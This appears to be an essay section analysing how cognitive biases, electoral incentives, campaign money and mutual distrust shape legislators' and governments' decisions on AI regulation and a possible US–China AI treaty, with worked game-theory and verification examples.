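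Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by doing nothing. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron described a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the disease but kill some children. Many participants would accept the vaccine only if it killed far fewer than 10 in 10,000, although any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 would save lives overall. A parent might feel responsible for a death from the vaccine but not for one from the disease.

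Omission bias and status quo bias both usually favour leaving AI unregulated where no law exists. A legislator may fear blame for a rule that delays a cancer drug more than blame for an accident that a rule could have prevented. The two biases conflict when a law will take effect unless legislators postpone it, because doing nothing then brings change. Omission bias favours letting the law take effect, while status quo bias favours postponing it.

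Either bias can also make people too strict. An official who licenses AI systems may feel worse about approving a dangerous system, because approval is an action, than about blocking a medical one that would have saved lives. Someone who wants schools and workplaces to stay as they are may want tight limits on AI because it would change them. Jacobson and colleagues describe a 2019 Idaho bill that shows how hard it can be to say what the status quo is. The bill regulated algorithms that help decide which defendants stay in jail before trial. A representative of the state's defence lawyers opposed it, arguing that the existing bail system was already unfair, while bias in the algorithms was "a theoretical potential problem". A strict rule on the algorithms would have helped preserve that system.

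No published experiment appears to have tested either bias in legislators' decisions about AI. Sheffer's question about the two economic plans would be easy to adapt. Half the legislators would read that their state requires safety tests for AI systems and is considering dropping the requirement. The other half would read that their state has no such requirement and is considering adding one. If support for the tests were higher in the first group, by more than the drawbacks of switching could justify, the legislators would be showing status quo bias. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest an easy precaution against a related problem, which is to give each policymaker the options in a different random order.

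People may also do nothing because they think they have no choice. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studied US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which industry witnesses often described AI as unstoppable. For instance, William Dally of the chip company NVIDIA said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". The study argues that this idea affected how senators saw their own role. Transcripts can show that senators heard the argument and sometimes repeated it, but they can't show that senators would have passed more laws without it.

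### When waiting is reasonable

A legislator who prefers to wait isn't necessarily biased. Early rules may target the wrong problem. When the European Commission proposed its AI law in April 2021, the draft focused on particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and legislators later had to add rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Waiting can also avoid the burden of a rule that turns out to be unnecessary.

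Suppose a rule would cost society 10 units, there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, and a year of research will show whether it is. Passing the rule now costs 10. If legislators wait, society pays for the rule only if the danger is real, but in that case it also suffers any harm, *L*, that the delay made unavoidable. The expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × (10 + *L*), so waiting is better if *L* is below 40.

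The answer changes if legislators can repeal the rule. If an unnecessary rule lasts only a year and costs 2 units, acting now has an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, and waiting is better only if *L* is below 8. Temporary rules are therefore easier to justify early than permanent ones if legislators do repeal them, but status quo bias could keep an unnecessary rule in place for decades.

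Critics of waiting usually reply that AI may become harder to control. David Collingridge described this problem for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and users depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive. AI fits this pattern in some ways, since nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it for download. In the example, this difficulty would make *L* larger, and if the harm were the loss of human control over AI, *L* could exceed any plausible cost of a rule.

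Waiting may also fail to produce better information. The forecasters who argued about AI for months disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start, and a disaster would settle the question only after the harm was done. Waiting makes more sense if governments use the time to learn, for example by requiring companies to report accidents. In the economic model in Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), society gradually learns how dangerous a technology is, and it is usually best to adopt the technology slowly at first. The prospect of better information can therefore be a reason to slow the adoption of AI as well as a reason to delay laws about it.

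A legislator with good reasons to wait should be able to say what evidence would justify acting and roughly when it might appear. A legislator who keeps asking for more time after that evidence arrives is more likely to be biased or to have another reason for not acting.

### Why clear-sighted politicians may neglect prevention

Voters may not reward officials for preventing disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US disaster spending with county results in presidential elections. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent money on relief after disasters, but not where it had spent money on preparing for them. They estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Even a president who knew this would have had an electoral reason to spend too little on preparation.

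Prevention is hard to reward because voters rarely see it work. Suppose a law would halve the annual chance of a serious AI accident from 2% to 1%. Over a four-year term, the chance of no accident would rise from about 92% to 96%. Voters would notice the law's costs in every term, but the law would spare them an accident in only about 4% of terms. The risk of extinction gives politicians even less electoral incentive to act, because no voters would be left to punish them for failing to prevent it.

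Voters who ignore prevention may not be making a mistake. Sean Gailmard and John Patty argued in *Preventing Prevention* (2019) that voters often can't tell necessary precautions from wasteful spending that benefits a politician's friends. If so, they may sensibly withhold approval until a disaster shows what was needed. Healy and Malhotra's results also come from floods and storms, for which relief puts money directly into voters' hands. Most Americans already say they want safety rules for AI, so a politician might gain votes by proposing one, even if nobody ever learned whether it worked.

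Incentives and biases need different remedies. Better briefings could help a legislator who underestimates the danger of AI, but not one who understands it and expects to lose votes by acting. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking legislators anonymously how great they think the danger is and what policy they would choose if they weren't running again. If their answers showed much more concern than their votes did, incentives would explain the difference better than bias.

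### AI money in the 2026 elections

Election spending changes the same incentives. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on US elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, got much of its money from OpenAI investors and an OpenAI executive. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) described the industry's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who promote them. A rival network, Public First, supports regulation.

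Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) analysed the two networks' spending for The Intercept. The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to a summary of the analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Of this, $21.3 million was spent supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI bill and was running for Congress. Bores lost in June but said the spending had drawn attention to AI.

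No one can tell from one race whether the money decided it. But other legislators could reasonably conclude that writing an AI bill may attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising. They might then avoid the subject without changing their minds about the danger.

The industry had less success in November. Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October, and just 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested ones. Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including the candidate in their most expensive race (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, which opposed the industry's campaign against regulation, called the results "a crushing blow" to it. Republicans may have had a bad year for other reasons, but the results should make legislators less afraid of AI money.

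Money can also affect whom legislators listen to. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It told some offices, chosen at random, that these people were donors and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they knew they would be meeting donors. A legislator who hears mostly from AI companies, or only from campaigners against AI, could weigh every argument fairly and still end up with a distorted view, because the arguments were a biased sample.

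In Jacobson and colleagues' survey, Republican legislators placed much more importance on listening to private companies than Democrats did. Both parties were about equally willing to hear from academics on specific questions about AI's ethics or economic effects, so inviting academic witnesses may be the easiest way to broaden what legislators hear.

### What politicians think voters want

Politicians who want to follow public opinion on AI may misjudge it. Representatives can respond only to what they think the public wants, a link that Walgrave, Soroka and colleagues examine in *Revisiting elite perceptions as mediator of elite responsiveness to public opinion* (2022). In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron compared district opinion on nine issues with the guesses of 3,765 American politicians in 2012 and 2014.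 Politicians from both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, Republicans more so than Democrats.

Broockman and Skovron suspected that politicians overestimated how conservative voters were because they heard from an unrepresentative group. Republican citizens were especially likely to contact them at the time. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) fits this explanation. It reports that state legislators respond to national politicians and local constituents, and most of all to politically active supporters of the parties. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland and found that most of them made the same mistake.

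Giving politicians the facts has not done much to correct their misperceptions. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 American legislators free access to data on their constituents' opinions (*Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, 2021). Only 11% looked at the data, and those who did were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions afterwards.

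The politicians may be less wrong than they seem, because polls are an imperfect standard. National polls have regularly found that more than 80% of Americans support background checks for all gun sales, but Maine's voters narrowly rejected such a law in 2016. A Maine legislator who thought the polls exaggerated support would have predicted the vote well. Polls on AI could mislead in the same way, since support for safety standards might shrink considerably after months of advertising about lost jobs and competition with China.

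Nobody appears to have measured whether legislators misjudge their constituents' views on regulating AI. The closest evidence is the Punchbowl News survey, in which congressional staffers correctly expected few voters to treat AI as a main issue. But staffers could be right about that and still underestimate how many people want AI regulated.

If Broockman and Skovron's pattern applies to AI, legislators probably underestimate support for regulation, particularly among Republican voters, most of whom wanted stricter rules in October. But many more people may contact legislators about AI after a frightening warning like Coxon's, and a legislator who treats those messages as typical would overestimate how much voters care about AI.

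## Misjudging rival countries in AI negotiations

A legislator who favours limits on AI may still vote against them, fearing that another country will ignore such limits and pull ahead. In the United States, that country is usually China. The fear could be justified, or biases could be making China seem more hostile and less trustworthy than it is. Whether the fear is justified matters most for proposals that need both countries to cooperate, such as a treaty to halt the most dangerous kinds of AI development.

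### The claim that biases favour hawks

Foreign-policy hawks distrust rivals and favour confrontation, while doves favour concessions and cooperation. In *Hawkish Biases*, Kahneman and Renshon (2009) argue that nearly all the biases psychologists have discovered make hawks' advice seem more convincing than it should. They judge this against what a knowledgeable but uninvolved observer would think. This standard is weak because observers also disagree, and anyone looking back at a conflict knows how it ended.

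According to the blog post *Do Biases Favor Hawks?*, Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon argued in 2007 that every known bias favours hawks. By 2009 they called the biases hypotheses and admitted they had found "no deep reason" for the pattern. Most of the experiments they cite were not about conflict. Renshon, a political scientist, also told Harvard Magazine that biases are not the main explanation for war.

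How far biases favor hawkish choices depends partly on which biases are counted. Kahneman and Renshon discuss seven but leave out omission bias, which should make leaders slower to start a war. They also acknowledge that optimism can make leaders too hopeful about peace talks. With AI, a hawkish choice would be to race for more powerful systems or to refuse an agreement, and three of the seven biases seem especially likely to encourage it.

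### Reading hostile character into a rival's acts

The fundamental attribution error is the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. In a 1967 experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed each writer's real opinion of him, on a scale from 10 (against) to 70 (for). When the writers had chosen their side, the average guess was 59.6 for pro-Castro essays and 17.4 for anti-Castro essays. When an instructor had assigned the side, the averages were still 44.1 and 22.9, although an assigned essay is weak evidence of its writer's opinion.

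Kahneman and Renshon call the difference between the two conditions minor, which understates how much participants allowed for the writers' circumstances. Learning that the side was assigned halved the gap between the guesses, from 42 points to 21, though this adjustment was still too small.

When someone we dislike does something good, the error reverses and we put it down to circumstances. Daniel Heradstveit found this pattern in interviews with political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria. A government that reasons this way will take a rival's threats as proof of hostility and its concessions as proof that pressure works. Thinking for longer may not help. In one experiment, people who spent several minutes considering the motives of the other players in a computer game became more suspicious of them.

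Leaders also tend to assume that their own good intentions are obvious. During the Korean War, American-led forces advanced towards the Chinese border, and China intervened, as it had warned it would. The US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, later wrote that the Chinese could have had "no possible shred of evidence" that these forces threatened them.

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and American officials said they wanted to keep the chips from China's military. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of trying to preserve its technological hegemony. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, had said in a speech that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies. The ministry's accusation could be an example of the attribution error, but an uninvolved observer who had read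 Sullivan's speech might well have agreed with it.

### Overconfidence about winning

Overconfidence about winning is a form of optimism bias. If American officials put their country's chance of leading in AI at 80% and Chinese officials put theirs at 60%, the estimates add up to 140%, so at least one must be too high. Kahneman and Renshon argue that wars generally begin when both sides think they will probably win.

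Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues ran a war game in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants ranked themselves against the other players, then led imaginary countries for six rounds in which they could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. Most were too optimistic, and those who launched unprovoked attacks were especially so, though this difference was statistically significant only among men. The researchers measured confidence but did not vary it, so aggressive people may just tend to be confident too.

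Accurate information can reduce people's overconfidence about their own country. In *Triumphalism and the Inconvenient Truth* (2021), a study that did not concern AI, Haifeng Huang found that Chinese citizens overestimated how highly people elsewhere thought of China. Giving them the real figures lowered their expectations of China's success abroad.

Americans who worry about falling behind China have the opposite attitude, which can start a race just as well. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and they demanded more missiles in response. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviets had only a handful. Albert Wohlstetter's *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) showed that for much of the 1960s, American analysts then predicted fewer missiles than the Soviets went on to build. A bias in one direction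 does not easily explain why the same intelligence services first overestimated a rival and then underestimated it.

### Reactive devaluation

Reactive devaluation is rating a proposal lower because a rival made it. The psychologist Lee Ross, who named it with Constance Stillinger, reviewed the evidence in a later chapter (Ross, 1995, *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*). In the original experiment, Stillinger and colleagues stopped pedestrians in the United States and described a plan for drastic cuts to both American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Only the supposed author varied:

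| Supposed author of the plan | Thought it favoured the United States or was even-handed |
|---|---|
| US President Ronald Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
| Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

Support for the plan was 36 percentage points lower when it was attributed to Gorbachev instead of the analysts, but only 10 points higher when it was attributed to Reagan. *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) found the same effect in an ongoing conflict. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when they read that Palestinians had written it. Jewish hawks also thought that a proposal from their own, dovish government was bad for their people, but Jewish doves did not. People can therefore devalue proposals from domestic opponents too, and some Republicans might rate an AI treaty lower because a Democratic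 president had negotiated it.

It can be reasonable to value a proposal less because a rival made it. As *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out, someone who isn't sure what a proposal is worth can learn something from who supports it. Suppose half of all possible arms deals favour the Soviet Union, and its leaders would propose 90% of those but only 30% of the rest. A deal they propose then has a 75% chance of favouring them (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15)). Pedestrians who knew little about missiles may have reasoned roughly like this. Experts who could work out the plan's effects themselves would have had less justification for judging it by who proposed it.

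In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. That September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the United Nations that the United States rejected international control of AI. His statement is poor evidence of reactive devaluation, because he was rejecting all such efforts, whoever proposed them. A better test would be to show American and Chinese officials the same safety rules and vary only which government had supposedly drafted them. No published experiment appears to have done this for AI.

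### Groups, leaders and the case for distrust

Presidents rarely decide alone, and one might hope that a room full of advisers would correct these errors. Joshua Kertzer and colleagues tested this in three large experiments, reported in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022). They studied reactive devaluation, the tendency to see a rival's harmful acts as deliberate, and risk-taking to avoid a loss. (An example of the last is preferring a 90% chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $900, although the average loss is the same.)

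Groups were as biased as individuals, with or without a leader. Diverse groups did no better than uniform ones and were slightly more likely to disagree. Discussion can cancel errors if one adviser guesses too high and another too low, but if they all lean the same way, so does their average. A real security council has intelligence reports and years of experience, which an experiment can't easily reproduce.

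Experience may help less than expected. Kertzer's *Re-assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2021) combined 162 comparisons from experiments on both political elites and ordinary citizens. The two groups usually reacted similarly, much as politicians did in the experiments on domestic policy.

Critics reply that distrust is sometimes right. Kahneman and Renshon concede that European politicians in the 1930s should have attributed Hitler's aggression to his character rather than to Germany's treatment after the First World War. In *Strategic Instincts* (2020), Dominic Johnson goes further and argues that biases such as overconfidence and suspicion can help a country, partly because trusting an enemy may do far more harm than offending a friend. Critics can also point to the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous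 programme to make them.

### A two-country example

A simple example shows when a misjudgement of this kind would matter. Two countries each choose whether to race ahead with dangerous AI or hold back. The payoffs to either country are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back yields 4*p* on average, and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* must exceed two thirds.

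Suppose the true chance that the rival will hold back is 75%. Holding back would yield 3 on average and racing 2.75, so the country should hold back. If it misjudges the chance as 60%, it will expect 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so it will race. Once the rival responds by racing too, each gets 2 instead of the 4 each would have had if both had held back.

The same error would not change a country's decision further from the threshold. A country that sees an 80% chance of its rival holding back, when the true chance is 95%, still holds back. One that sees a 25% chance when the true figure is 40% still races, as it should. Too much trust can also do harm. A country that sees a 75% chance when the true figure is 60% will hold back when racing would have served it better on average.

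The example also counters part of Johnson's case for suspicion. The threshold is two thirds rather than one half because a country loses 2 points by holding back when its rival races, but only 1 by racing when its rival holds back. The payoffs already account for the danger of trusting an enemy, so a country that also lowers its estimate of *p* to be safe counts that danger twice.

Overconfidence and reactive devaluation would affect the payoffs rather than *p*. A country that is too sure of winning might value a race between the two countries at 3.5 instead of 2, which raises the threshold to 78%. A country that undervalues a treaty because its rival drafted it might value joint restraint at 3.5 instead of 4, which raises the threshold to 80%. Either country would race even if it correctly estimated a 75% chance that its rival would show restraint.

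Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, because it is worth 5 rather than 4 if the rival holds back and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both countries would still prefer joint restraint to a race, but removing every bias about the rival would not change either country's best choice. Game theorists call this version a prisoner's dilemma, and the version in which racing alone is worth 3 a stag hunt. Explanations that blame a race on mistrust assume something like a stag hunt.

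### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

The Associated Press reports that Trump has resisted slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. The argument is that advanced AI will give the leading country great military and economic power, that China will not slow down just because the United States does, that China is close enough to overtake the United States during a slowdown, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers a slowdown would avoid. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a comfortable lead would also make AI safer, because the leader would have time to stop and fix problems.

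Someone could accept each of these steps without being biased, but whether China would overtake the United States depends on how long the American slowdown lasts. If China were eight months behind and kept up its pace, a three-month delay for safety tests would leave the United States five months ahead, while a one-year pause would leave it four months behind. China might also slow down if its progress had come partly from learning from American systems.

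People who make this argument usually assume that the winner of the race would control its AI, in which case racing alone might well have a payoff of 5. If the winner would probably lose control, the payoff could be 3 or much less. AI risk researcher Katja Grace made this point in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Two people could agree about China's intentions and still disagree about whether to race, because one thinks alignment is nearly solved and the other doesn't.

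More accurate knowledge of a rival doesn't always make AI development safer. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can develop AI faster by taking fewer precautions. In their model, the danger was greater when the teams disliked each other more, and also when they knew more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows its rival is just behind has a strong reason to skip precautions.

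Another bias that Kahneman and Renshon describe may make the argument about China more persuasive than it should be. In their example, Israeli hawks in the 1970s opposed returning the Sinai desert to Egypt because it would be valuable in a war, but neglected the chance that returning it would make war less likely. A country's overall risk of defeat is the chance of war multiplied by the chance of losing it. If racing in AI cut a country's chance of losing a war, if one broke out, from 40% to 30% but doubled the chance of war from 10% to 20%, its overall risk of defeat would rise from 4% to 6%. With other numbers, racing could make the country safer, so the bias alone doesn't show that racing is a mistake.

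### How Americans and Chinese see each other

In a Pew survey from spring 2025, 77% of Americans viewed China unfavourably and 33% called it an enemy, both down from the year before. These opinions don't show what people expect China to do about AI, because someone can dislike a government and still think it would keep a treaty that served its interests.

Good evidence on the Chinese public is scarcer, and people in China may hesitate to give pollsters answers their government would dislike. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) found that Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation of AI, but this could reflect confidence in their own government as easily as distrust of foreign ones.

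Some experts in the United States and China agree about the dangers of AI. In March 2024, scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and jointly called for limits such as a ban on AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval. The participants had chosen to attend a meeting on AI safety, so they may not be typical of experts in either country. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement included no means of checking compliance, and neither leader gave up anything he was known to want.

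To find out whether either side misjudges the other, researchers could ask American officials how likely China would be to keep a particular AI agreement, and ask Chinese officials anonymously what they would advise their government to do. If the Americans expected much less cooperation than the Chinese officials recommended, the Americans would probably be too suspicious. Researchers could also make the same comparison with the countries reversed. No such survey of officials appears to exist, so the claim that the two governments misjudge each other on AI is still a guess.

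### Verifying an agreement

Two governments that distrust each other can still reach an agreement if each can check what the other does. In 1986, pedestrians who were asked about an arms plan rated it lower when told it came from Gorbachev. A year later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that let their inspectors visit each other's missile sites.

Verification would also change the payoffs in the two-country example. Take the version in which racing alone pays 5, and suppose that inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to start racing too. Cheating then pays 3.5 on average (half of 5 plus half of 2), which is less than the 4 from joint restraint. Holding back against a cheat pays 1 on average instead of 0. Holding back is the better choice if *p* exceeds two thirds, as in the original game, so the decision again depends on trust.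 If the chance of catching a cheat were below one third, racing would remain the better choice whatever the rival did.

AI is harder to inspect than missiles because software is easy to copy and hide. Most inspection proposals therefore focus on the chips that companies need in large numbers to train the most powerful systems. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that these chips occasionally save a record of the system they are training. Developers would have to explain how they trained it, and inspectors would check the explanation against the records on a sample of chips. This could work only if the inspectors knew where nearly all the chips were. A treaty would also have to keep up with better training methods, which let developers do more with fewer chips.

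Inspection can also give away secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that governments often reject agreements because any monitoring good enough to catch cheating would also expose them to attack. An inspector who examined an American training run closely might learn how to repeat it in China. If a government refuses inspections for this reason, its rival could easily conclude, wrongly, that it plans to cheat.

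### Race framing and support for international rules

Telling people that a rival is building a technology can make them want it more. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz found that Americans were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups might do so. An enemy's weapons are a relevant fact, so this needn't be a bias, but it suggests that polls that don't mention rivals overstate opposition to a dangerous technology.

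Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested framing for AI more directly in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They told Americans that an AI arms race with China was beginning, and some participants also read a short article about either staying ahead of China or the dangers of a race. Everyone then rated two statements, one supporting more investment in military AI to keep up with China and the other supporting cooperation with China even if it meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people agreed weakly with both, and their answers were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). Those who had read about the dangers of an arms race agreed more with cooperation than with investment. Zhang and Dafoe collected the data in 2018, when few people had used a chatbot or heard much about AI.

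The broadest recent evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg, who surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Lundgren and Tallberg varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected respondents' choices.

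Safety had the largest effect on people's choices. Across all seven countries, they were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. They also favoured international over national rules, but only by about 3 points. This preference was stronger for AI in warfare than for AI in workplaces or policing.

Respondents in the two countries that matter most for an AI treaty did not share the preference for international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference, which fits the almost even split among voters in the Fox News poll. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in leading AI countries are protecting their country's competitive position, which would be self-interest rather than error. Distrust of other countries would produce the same answers, and the experiment can't separate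 the two explanations because the proposals didn't say which countries would take part or how anyone would check compliance. Adding those details might make Americans more or less supportive of international rules.

Americans clearly preferred safety to innovation. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but the difference could have been due to chance. Well-educated, well-paid professionals and managers cared less about safety relative to innovation than other respondents did, but they supported international rules about as much. If officials resemble this group, governments may be more willing to race to develop AI than their citizens are.

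American voters don't seem to be demanding a race with China. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she didn't accept the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it". But respondents could call both goals important, and a politician can appeal to both by arguing that American leadership is the only way to keep AI under human control. Pollsters could find out how many people accept that argument by asking them to choose between keeping the lead and signing a treaty with inspections.
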